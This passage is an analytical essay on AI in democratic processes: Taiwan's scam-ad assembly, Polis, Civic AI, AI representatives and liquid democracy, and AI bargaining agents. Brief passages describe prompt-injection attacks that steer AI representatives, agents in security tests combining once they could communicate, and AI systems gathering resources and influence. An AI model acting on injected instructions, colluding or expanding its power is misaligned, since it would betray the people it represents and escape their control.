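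These problems are worst on the open internet, where a programme has no other way to know who its donors are. A town that wanted residents to divide part of its budget could give everyone on its electoral roll the same amount to donate. Nobody could quickly add a hundred fake residents to the roll, and residents could challenge a wrongful exclusion in court. The town would still have to watch for people who sell their share or let someone else control it. People missing from the roll, such as recent migrants, would have no say.

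## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on scam advertising and community-run AI

Organizers can also keep out fake accounts by choosing whom to invite. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Opening extra accounts doesn't get anyone more seats, and a few hundred people can study a question that most voters have no time for.

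In 2024, fraudsters were flooding Taiwan's internet with ads in which AI-generated copies of trusted public figures recommended fake investments. The government responded by holding a citizens' assembly, which Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, described in a speech at Oxford in March 2026. According to Tang, 447 citizens chosen by lottery discussed the problem online, and 85% endorsed a core package of measures. Within a year, scam ads that impersonated someone had fallen by 94%. Official records confirm much of this account, but both percentages mean less than they seem to.

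### Who took part and what they did

The assembly met online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organizers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. They then selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people took part in 44 groups and that 436 of them completed surveys before and after the assembly. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who worked in digital jobs.

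Tang has said that the participants also mirrored the population in education and occupation, but this does not match the ministry's figures. About 88% had a university degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the target was 54%. The organizers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which could not correct the imbalance. People who rarely go online therefore had little voice, even though fake videos may fool them more easily.

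Software from Stanford University chaired the groups of about ten, setting the order of speakers, timing their turns, encouraging quiet members and transcribing the discussion. Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and each group chose two questions to put to a panel of experts. Tang says that AI only facilitated, and that members had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. The records support the first claim, but the published percentages come from individual questionnaires, in which participants scored options that the organizers had written in advance.

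### What 85% of them supported

Most of the options concerned false information in general rather than scams. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics, beginning with whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The table covers some of the options and shows how many participants supported each one, meaning they rated it at least 6 out of 10.

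| Option | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government bears primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms pay large fines if they harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that break the standards stay suspended until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| An independent citizens' group oversees fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
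| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The first three results are all close to 85%, but the ministry reports no vote on a package. The first two options are also in tension, yet at least 71% of participants must have supported both. Participants clearly wanted somebody to take charge but did not settle who. None of the published questions covered whether advertisers should have to prove their identity or whether platforms should compensate victims, the two ideas the later law is best known for.

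All six options were more popular before the discussion, so discussion did not create this support either. But the large drop in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that participants were not just approving whatever the organizers offered. They also did slightly better on a factual quiz afterwards, and the share who thought their opinion mattered in their community rose from 44% to 61%.

### From the assembly to the law

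According to Tang, the government proposed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in May 2024 and parliament passed it in July. Since 30 November 2024, large advertising platforms have had to verify who places and pays for ads, and to remove fraudulent ads by a deadline once the authorities report them. Tang adds that a platform that runs an ad without checking the advertiser's identity shares liability for victims' losses. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government fined Meta, Facebook's owner, a total of NT$16 million (about $533,000) in 2025 for failing to disclose who had sponsored ads.

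The law is binding, but it's hard to tell whether the 447 citizens influenced its content. The ministry says the draft met public expectations, for instance by requiring ads to disclose deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos of people). However, the government was already moving in this direction. A law on investment ads took effect in June 2023, and by the end of that year the police had asked platforms to remove about 50,000 of them, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

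The assembly may have given the new law legitimacy or helped it pass quickly, but there is little evidence that it changed the law's content. A government could make an assembly's influence easier to see by announcing in advance which decision the assembly will inform, then replying to each recommendation in writing.

### What happened to the scam ads

Tang's speech gives no source for the 94% fall. The closest official figures come from a scanner that the Ministry of Digital Affairs has used since December 2023 to look for scams on advertising platforms. The ministry's *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2025), a report to parliament, counts 38,139 impersonation ads in the worst week of 2024 and about 902 a week in January 2025, a fall of 98%. The improvement has lasted, with an average of about 670 a week in June 2026, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026).

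Starting from the worst week exaggerates the fall, though. If a typical week in 2024 had brought 5,000 such ads, the drop to 902 would have been 82%. The scanner also counts only the ads it can find. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads of all kinds in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026. That is nearly 90,000 a week, more than twice the number of impersonation ads the scanner found at its peak. If Meta now catches more ads before anyone sees them, the scanner's count will fall even if fraudsters are trying as hard as ever.

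Identity checks probably helped, since a fraudster who has to give a real name is easier to catch. But the count was already low two months after the platforms' new duties began, and several other efforts had started earlier. In 2024 a Taiwanese anti-fraud team began using AI to inspect more than 500,000 ads and posts a month (Taipei Times, 2024). That spring, before parliament passed the law, Meta took down more than 46,500 fraudulent ads aimed at Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2024). In late May the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a mailbox for complaints from impersonated celebrities, some of whom said the problem was under control months before the law's duties applied.

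Scam calls and text messages, which the advertising rules do not cover, also fell by 37% in 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) reported. This suggests Taiwan's wider campaign against fraud was working.

Some fraudsters may have switched from ads to other methods. The international anti-scam alliance GASA (2026) found that people in Taiwan were encountering substantially more scams through social media and messaging apps. The figures for scam ads also conflict. Taiwan's financial regulator counted 7.1% more reports of scam ads on Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to 陳 (2025), although people may have become better at spotting and reporting them.

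Reported fraud cases of all kinds fell by about a fifth, from about 19,000 a month in 2024 to 15,000 in July 2025, according to the Taipei Times. Reported cases measure what happened to victims more directly than a count of ads does.

### How Polis finds agreement

Unlike the assembly, an earlier Taiwanese experiment called vTaiwan let participants select themselves, as Tang noted in a conversation published on archive.tw. vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied parliament over a trade deal with China. Volunteer software developers wanted to show that the public could help write laws, and they opened the discussion to anyone with an internet connection.

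Their main tool was Polis, a program in which participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It has no reply button, so nobody can start an argument under someone else's statement. Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal component analysis to find the patterns that best explain how the rows differ. It then draws a map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides them into a few groups.

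Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to support. In simplified form, it multiplies together the shares of each group that agree with a statement. Suppose 80 participants in a debate about taxis favour the ride-hailing company Uber and 20 favour taxi drivers.

| Statement | Uber's supporters who agree | Taxi drivers' supporters who agree | All who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
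| Uber drivers should not need a licence | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Every driver should insure their passengers | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement would win a poll, but the second scores more than five times as high because both sides can accept it. People who want attention for their ideas therefore have a reason to write something their opponents could support. In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis in a real dispute over Uber. After about three weeks, participants had found principles that most of them shared, and the government later wrote rules for app-based taxis that reflected some of those principles.

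Under this scoring, a statement can score very well without settling anything, such as one that everyone should be safe on the road. Multiplication also gives a small group almost a veto, which protects minorities but creates an incentive to cheat. If someone created enough fake accounts to form a third group that agreed with only a tenth of statements, the insurance proposal's score could fall from 0.49 to 0.049.

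Agreement among participants did not guarantee a result, either. In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to work out conditions for selling alcohol online, but officials had no legal duty to adopt what participants agreed, and Taiwan kept its ban on such sales for years afterwards. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, a project on the governance of AI, therefore recommends connecting deliberations to outcomes that matter to the participants, such as specific decisions or legislation. This would also have helped the 2024 assembly, which chose its participants more representatively than vTaiwan but had no more power over the government.

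### Many small AI systems

Tang now wants communities to govern the AI itself as well as advise on rules for it. Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher on social care at Oxford, have proposed what they call Civic AI. A school, a clinic, a union or a neighbourhood association would each have its own AI system, and the people affected by a system could inspect it, contest its decisions, replace it or shut it down. Tang calls these systems *kami*, after the spirits of Japanese tradition that each belong to a place, because each system would be limited to its own community.

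Tang has run a model on a small computer during a flight, without an internet connection. A community can therefore keep a working model on hardware it controls. Few communities could train such a model themselves, so most would depend on a developer to release one. They can still decide how to use it. For instance, OpenAI and the nonprofit ROOST have released a content moderation model that applies whatever rules a community writes in ordinary language.

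The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* sets out six principles for these systems. Tang and Green call the principles the 6-Pack of Care and adapt them from the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes care as a process that begins with noticing a need and includes checking whether the help worked. The table shows what each principle could require in one of Tang's examples, where a city launches a chatbot after a flood to help people apply for emergency cash.

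| Principle | Question it raises | Possible requirement for the flood chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Whose needs have officials missed? | Accept voice messages, and let people correct its record of what they said |
| Responsibility | Who answers for failures? | Name an official in charge, and publish deadlines and remedies |
| Competence | Does it work, and do its failures stay small? | Log every decision, and test it alongside human staff before relying on it |
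| Responsiveness | Can the people it harms force a repair? | Let applicants appeal to someone who can overturn a refusal |
| Solidarity | Can people leave? | Use open standards, so that the city can change supplier and keep its records |
| Symbiosis | Can the community end it? | Switch it off after the emergency, and require a new vote before it takes on other tasks |

Tang treats the six as a minimum, so a system that fails one is not ready for use. Several resemble rules that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, such as the rule that monitors answer to users. The last of the six is the most important for human agency, because it limits the system's power even when everyone is pleased with it. For example, a popular flood chatbot could not gradually take over the work of the city's housing office.

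Green describes seeing something like the second principle in practice in the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025). People who receive care, people who provide it, policymakers and technology companies met over two years to discuss AI in British social care. Together they worked out what responsible use would mean, and the companies then wrote a pledge to follow it. This gave people who receive care an early say, but the pledge is voluntary, so a careless company can decline to sign.

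Running many separate systems also takes a lot of work. A town might need one for its schools, one for its clinics and one for its buses, each with residents who read the logs and hear appeals. Tang accepts that this is less efficient than a single system, but argues that the variety is worth it because the failure of one system would not disable the others. If AI took over much paid work, people might at least have more time to help run these systems.

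### Could small systems survive a large one?

When Tang presented the idea to an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, several readers doubted that systems with a limited scope could last alongside ones built to expand. An AI without such limits can gather more money, computing power and influence than one confined to a single town. Suppose a thousand towns each run a system of fixed size, and a company starts with one of the same size that doubles every year. After ten years, the company's system would be bigger than all the towns' systems combined.

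Tang agreed that this is the central question and said the answer depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If attack is easier, the critics are right. But societies can work to make defence easier, for example by requiring proof that a real person stands behind each account or ad. Small systems that share information and help each other could then hold out against a larger one.

This is a reasonable answer to an attack, but a large AI may not need to attack. It could offer a town better schooling at half the price, and the town might voluntarily switch off its own system, which is how gradual disempowerment would proceed. Another reader challenged Tang on this commercial pressure, and Tang proposed changing the market so that companies earn less by locking customers in. Open standards would let the town leave later, but they wouldn't give it a reason to give up better, cheaper schooling.

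Taiwan's experience suggests that national regulation is a stronger defence. The government required Meta to check its advertisers' identities and fined it for not disclosing them. No village or school could have done this, however well its own AI worked. Local systems probably need a state that can restrain the large ones, but Tang's proposal does not explain what would keep that state responsive to its citizens.

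One critic also doubted that the small systems would stay small. The critic argued that any AI good enough at pursuing a goal will tend to find that more resources and influence help, whatever its designers intended. Tang would therefore limit each system's tasks, budget and speed from outside rather than rely on its motives. In cancer research, one system might simulate proteins and another share results between laboratories, but no system would have the open-ended goal of curing cancer. Such limits are sensible, but agents with separate tasks can still combine, as the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests did once they found a way to talk to each other.

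Another reader was more hopeful, suggesting that many specialized systems might turn out to be more efficient than one giant model, since retraining a very large model takes a lot of energy. Communities could also share their knowledge only with AI systems that follow agreed rules. This would give people leverage only while AI needed their knowledge, just as striking workers have leverage only while their employer can't replace them.

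### When the majority controls the system

A community can also misuse an AI that obeys it perfectly. If homeowners in the flooded city outnumbered renters, they could vote to pay emergency cash only to people with a property deed. The chatbot would carry out the community's decision, and the renters would get nothing.

Tang proposes several protections. Everyone could audit the system and contest its decisions. Tools like Polis would give smaller groups extra weight when the community wrote its rules, so a proposal that renters hated would score badly. Because people belong to several communities at once, a renter whom the city ignored might get help from the AI system of a union or a tenants' association. Anyone could also leave, although moving would be hard for someone who had just lost their belongings in a flood.

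These protections work only if somebody can enforce them against the majority. Tang acknowledges this indirectly by following Tronto's view that care can guide politics only where democratic institutions already guarantee people's rights. The renters would need a court outside the city's control that could read the chatbot's log and order the city to change its rules.

In the same online debate, a critic worried that an AI shaped by one set of values would keep its community loyal to those values forever. Tang replied that the system would follow whatever rules the community wrote, so people who changed their minds could change the rules immediately. The critic then imagined a community whose AI had persuaded every member to accept horrific cruelty. Its members would not rewrite the rules, go to court or use their right to leave. Outsiders could inspect the AI for signs of manipulation, but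 they would need the power to enter the community uninvited and a way to tell people the AI had misled from people who simply disagreed with them.

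## AI representatives that deliberate and vote for people

Taiwan's assembly had room for 447 people, and each of them had to give up an afternoon. Hardly anyone could do that for every decision that affects them. AI representatives might remove this limit. An AI representative is a system that learns one person's views and then deliberates or votes for that person, who doesn't need to be present.

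Most AI systems in public debates help people deliberate rather than deliberating and voting for them. In Taiwan, software only facilitated the discussion. Other systems draft a statement that the whole group might accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that collective decisions are legitimate when they result from reasoned discussion. Participants write down their opinions, a language model drafts a common statement, the participants criticize the draft, and the model revises it. In a large British study, participants rated its statements higher than those written by human mediators.

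An AI that chairs a discussion or drafts text for it still leaves people to speak for themselves. They have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and the time this takes limits how many can take part. An AI representative saves them that time, but somebody has to check that it says what they would have said.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. A new user talks to an agent, which asks about their opinions and saves what it considers important to its memory, a text file. The user also sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. Each time, the agent joins any discussion where it judges that it knows the user well enough, and writes a short opinion in the user's name without asking first. If the user instead sends it to a particular discussion, it interviews them about the topic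 beforehand.

Each agent can read all the opinions but doesn't talk to the other agents directly. It may propose a statement for the whole group if an important position seems to be missing. Every agent then ranks the proposed statements. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which always chooses the statement that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. New statements can arrive at any time, and the site places each one in the middle of every agent's ranking until the agent moves it.

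Users can read and change everything their agent produces, and the site then recalculates the result. Once a week, the site emails each user about the recent action by their agent that another AI system judged most likely to misrepresent them.

Few people used these controls. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had revised one. There is some reason to doubt that the other 83 were content with their opinions. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

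Low and colleagues also measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those they wrote after an interview about the topic, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. When an agent didn't know what its user thought, it probably wrote the language model's default answer.

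Mistakes are also tedious to undo. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future, but not what it has already written. If an agent has misunderstood its user in 50 discussions, the user has to find and fix all 50 opinions by hand.

The winning statements tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy). Statements from a single language model that read the same opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both specific and widely acceptable. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak because AI judges also decided which statements represented the users, and the judges disagreed. One preferred the specific statement to a plainer one in 26% of comparisons, and the other did in 87%.

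### What 746 people thought of being represented

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people directly. They first had agents draft policies in ordinary language for simulated people, but in 1,000 trial discussions the agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity. To study real disagreement, the researchers switched to having each group divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one side meant less for another. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

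The main experiment tested hypotheses published in advance. Each of its 746 American participants went through three procedures in random order. In one, called direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and decided the budget alone, using that interview and four invented ones.

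When participants compared the three at the end, they rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Representative over single AI | Direct discussion over single AI | Direct discussion over representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
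| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Ratings during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | Not significant |

Anthis and colleagues emphasize that the representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% figure fits the questionnaire, but in the comparison at the end, the representative closed only a little over half of the gap.

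None of the procedures involved other people, so participants in the "direct discussion" talked only with bots. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other people. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt it had been "steamrolled". Another found it hard to keep up with the bots in direct discussion.

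An agent's influence also depended on factors unrelated to the merits of its user's case. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further discussions among agents for simulated people and varied the agents' instructions. Agents that wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later moved the budget closer to what their person wanted. Asking for specific amounts also helped, more so when the agent didn't exaggerate them. Of the five language models in the experiment, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

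Once people learned this, many would tell their agents to be long-winded and stubborn. Limits on how often an agent may speak could keep this from escalating. Differences between models are a harder problem, because people who could afford a better model would get more of what they wanted.

### Predicting what Brazilians would choose

A representative could also predict its user's choices from data instead of interviewing them. In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which every citizen would have a software agent that helps them take part in many more decisions. People could support one party's health policy and another's tax policy without having to study both, rather than choosing between two parties' full platforms.

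*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), tests how well AI representatives could predict people's choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

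The best model got 76.7% of the choices right, compared with 50% for guessing, and three others got about 70%. They usually did better than assuming that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people always prefer Bolsonaro's. But all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one. Some models also gave inconsistent answers when the two proposals swapped places, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

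These models are a few years old, and newer ones may well be more accurate. But better accuracy would not solve the main problem, which is that the models had no information about what each person had said. Two left-wing women of the same age and education in the same city would get identical predictions, even if they disagreed about every proposal. If a model voted for them on this basis, its votes would stay the same even if one of them changed her mind, so she would have no influence.

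The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group thought. Choices from 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were overall. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. Such estimates would help an official who wants to know what the public thinks, but the official would still make the decision.

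### Delegating to other people

People can also delegate their votes to each other. Under liquid democracy, each voter either votes directly or gives their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on to a third person. Someone might let a friend who is a nurse vote for them on hospitals and a colleague vote for them on roads. Germany's Pirate Party and several blockchain-based organizations have used the system.

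The obvious danger of delegation is that one person can collect too many votes. A linguistics professor in the Pirate Party held so many that, according to Der Spiegel, his "vote was like a decree". In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia show that this can do harm even when everybody delegates to someone wiser. They assume that one of two options is correct and that each voter has some chance of picking it. Suppose 100 people are each right two thirds of the time, and all of them know an expert who is right 80% of the time. If all 101 vote, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If the 100 delegate to the expert, the group is right only as often as the expert is.

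Voters might try to avoid this by following a more careful rule, such as delegating only if they know several experts. Kahng and colleagues prove that no such rule is safe if voters look only at the people they know. A rule that never allows delegation can't improve on direct voting. But if a rule allows delegation in some situation, there is a large network in which many voters are in that situation and their votes all go to a handful of people. There is then a real chance that those few are all wrong, although direct voting would almost certainly have given the right answer. A central authority can prevent this by capping how many votes anyone may hold, as long as no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong.

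*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) proves that, even in the worst case, delegation does no harm in a large electorate if it raises the average voter's chance of being right and nobody holds more than a tiny share of the votes.

In experiments, though, people delegated far too much. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had groups of 5 or 15 people guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each member got a hint and knew how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 70%. A fifth of the members were experts, whose hints were right 70% of the time. In theory, only people whose hints were barely better than a coin toss should have delegated, about 22% of non-experts in small groups and 16% in large ones. Non-experts actually delegated between two and three and a half times as often.

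The differences in results were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because even ideal delegation would have raised the small groups' success rate only from 71.7% to 73.1%. Mooers and colleagues then used their data to simulate many more votes. When delegation and ordinary majority voting led to different answers, majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time. Letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate. A second experiment, in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, also favoured ordinary voting over delegation.

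### When representatives make the same mistake

If thousands of AI representatives run on the same language model, they can all be wrong in the same way. A cap on votes would not prevent this, because each representative, unlike the Pirate Party's professor, already holds only one vote.

Suppose 10,000 residents of a town vote through AI representatives on whether to close the high street to cars, and 5,200 of them are in favour.

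| What goes wrong | Votes cast wrongly | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5,200 | 4,800 |
| Each representative has a separate 10% chance of voting the wrong way | About 1,000 | About 5,160 | About 4,840 |
| The model misreads 4% of supporters as opponents | 208 | 4,992 | 5,008 |

The separate errors mostly cancel. They switch about 520 supporters' votes and about 480 opponents' votes, so the lead shrinks by only 80 votes. Luck could shift the result by a few dozen more, but the odds that it would reverse the outcome are less than one in a million. The shared error is only a fifth as common, but every mistake helps the same side, so the street stays open.

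Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether representatives are safe. If they were right 76.7% of the time, like the best model in Brazil, for everyone, and made their mistakes independently, the majority would still win more than 99 times in 100. But if they were right for 80% of opponents and only 75% of supporters, the plan would lose by about 5,140 votes to 4,860. This is why it matters that the Brazilian models were more accurate for some groups than for others.

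Representatives can also make the same mistakes because they read the same news. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid et al., 2026) studies what happens when people delegate their votes before a public report that may be misleading. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whatever the report says, while experts are right 95% of the time after an accurate report and 40% after a misleading one. If the two kinds of report are equally likely, each expert is right 67.5% of the time on average, which gives voters a reason to delegate to them. But a large panel of experts would be wrong after nearly every misleading report, and so about half the time, whereas a large electorate voting directly would almost always be right.

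Someone could also mislead representatives on purpose. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which a participant writes a contribution that acts as an instruction to the AI system reading it, for instance to play down opposing views. Such an attack could affect every representative that reads the contribution. About 80% of participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

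Representatives that all run on the same model share its errors. Running them on different models should help, but perhaps not by much. Some people on Habermolt used agents they ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions were just as alike as those of the site's own agents. Letting people choose their own models also brings back the problem of unequal influence, because some people get a better advocate than others.

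The town could at least check for shared errors by asking 1,000 randomly chosen residents to vote in person as well. If the model misread 4% of supporters, about 21 of these residents would find that their representative had voted against their wishes, and all of the errors would be in the same direction. Officials would then know not to trust such a close result.

### Having a say and learning to judge

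Using an AI representative might have a drawback even if it always voted as its user would. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that much of the value of deliberation comes from taking part. People who have to explain themselves to opponents learn about the issue, become more tolerant and are more willing to accept a decision they didn't want. People whose AI deliberates for them don't get these benefits. Those who let AI form their opinions may also get worse at forming their own.

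Enríquez and colleagues therefore want AI to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support active citizenship without replacing it. AI could translate, summarize long debates, or ask people questions that make them think about their reasons. In one experiment they cite, an AI system improved conversations between people who disagreed about politics by suggesting more considerate wording, without changing anyone's views on policy. Enríquez and colleagues are more comfortable with AI that finds agreement among statements people have written than with AI that writes the statement itself, so they would have some reservations about the Habermas Machine too.

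They also reject liquid democracy, citing experiments by Mooers and colleagues and explaining that people struggle to judge how good a delegate is. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mooers and colleagues told participants who the experts were. This makes the finding more worrying for AI representatives, since people may hand over their votes too readily even when they know exactly how much better the delegate is.

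The best argument for AI representatives is that many people don't take part now. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that turnout in Swiss federal votes averaged 47% between 2011 and 2024. It assumes, without direct evidence, that some non-voters would take part if they could delegate. Better summaries and translations don't give a nurse who works nights a free evening to take part. If she would otherwise have no voice, a representative extends her agency, as long as it accurately reflects her views.

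There is also some evidence that people keep thinking when an agent speaks for them. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small. However, some of the change in both cases may have occurred because people answered slightly differently the second time, and changing a budget doesn't show that someone has become better at weighing arguments.

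Whether a representative extends its user's agency or replaces it thus depends on what the user would otherwise have done, which may change over time. A resident who now attends council meetings might stop once the meetings consist mostly of agents exchanging long messages faster than anyone can read. Agents would then speak for people who had given up attending as well as for those who couldn't attend. The people who gave up would gradually lose the practice they need to notice when an agent misrepresents them. Habermolt's users rarely checked their agents even without this loss of practice.

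A council could slow this down by keeping some meetings for people only, and by letting agents speak only on topics their users have recently discussed with them. Agents without clear instructions would abstain, which would give more weight to people who had thought about the question, but the nurse would have a say in fewer decisions. The council could also require users to approve each vote, but it would then have to hold few enough votes for people to read what they were approving.

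## Personal AI agents that bargain over everyday conflicts

A vote produces one rule for everyone, even when people's AI representatives cast it. If a council decides that bars must clear their terraces at eleven, a bar has to do so even on nights when the only neighbour who minds the noise is away. The bar and its neighbours could often make a deal that suits them better, but few people want to spend their evenings negotiating over terrace hours. Some economists and AI researchers think that personal AI agents could negotiate for them.

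Noise from a bar's terrace is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose staying open late earns the bar 100 and costs its neighbour 60 in lost sleep. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the bar can offer 80 and both gain 20. If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbour would pay at most 60 to stop it, and the bar would refuse. The terrace stays open in both cases, and the law only determines whether the neighbour gets any money. If the noise cost the neighbour 150, the terrace would close whoever held the right.

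In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) used this kind of reasoning to challenge the view that governments must step in whenever one person's activity harms another. In Medema's (2020) precise version, if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will put resources to efficient use regardless of who starts with the rights. For the outcome also to be the same in each case, two further conditions must hold. Roughly, extra money must not change how much people value what they are bargaining over, and nobody can be too poor to make an offer for what they want.

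In practice, bargaining has transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. A bar owner and one neighbour can settle this in a conversation. With 300 neighbours, the negotiations might cost more than the terrace earns, so the council sets a closing time instead.

### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that would make the costs of bargaining very small. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. An agent might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip. It would then use these preferences to make many small bargains without bothering the user.

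In one of Krier's examples, a diesel delivery truck is about to drive past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for using the street, the neighbours' agents announce lower ones, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. Suppose the family asks for 3 and each of twenty neighbours asks for 0.05, for a total of 4. The truck takes the detour if it costs 2, but pays to use the street if the detour costs 6. A ban would force the truck to take the detour in both cases. If a woman in labour needed the street to get to hospital, the agents would drop their price to zero.

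Krier once lived in a part of London that closed its roads to through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With his system, a taxi driver could pay to cut through. An escrow account could hold the money until both sides had done their part, and the courts would deal with companies that refused to pay. The state would still enforce contracts and property rights. Krier would also have it prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, which nobody can sensibly price.

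The truck is a favourable case for bargaining because it can take another street, so a family that asks for far too much gets nothing. Residents have more power over a project that can go ahead only if they all agree.

### A building that needs everyone's consent

Suppose a developer wants to put up a building that the neighbours find ugly. Today this leads to a political fight over planning permission. Krier would have the developer's agent look for the price at which every homeowner would accept the building. If the homeowners want more than the site is worth to the developer, nothing gets built.

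Getting everyone to agree is hard even when almost everyone is willing. If each of 100 owners independently has a 99% chance of accepting a fair offer, the chance that they all accept is about 37%. With 300 owners, it is about 5%. Owners also have a reason to hold out, because the last one to sign can stop the whole project and might demand most of its profit.

Krier's answer is a voluntary bargaining club. Each resident privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone then receives a "common clearing price". Krier argues that residents do best to report their minimum honestly, because exaggerating it could prevent the deal and would not increase anyone's payment.

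The second half of this argument fails when one resident's minimum sets the price. If everyone gets the same payment and nobody accepts less than their minimum, the payment must at least equal the highest minimum. Suppose three residents would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer is secretly willing to pay up to 240 in total.

| Third resident's stated minimum | Payment to each resident | Total cost | Result for the third resident |
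|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 60 | 180 | Deal, but no gain |
| 75 | 75 | 225 | Deal, with a gain of 15 |
| 90 | 90 | 270 | No deal, and no loss |

The third resident gains nothing from a deal at the honest price, so loses nothing if exaggerating makes the deal fall through. The others can raise the price by exaggerating too. If the first resident claimed 75, their gain would rise from 50 to 65, but they would lose the whole 50 if the deal fell through. A common price can also block good projects. If the developer could pay only 150, the honest total of 180 would be too high, even though the building does the residents only 90 worth of harm.

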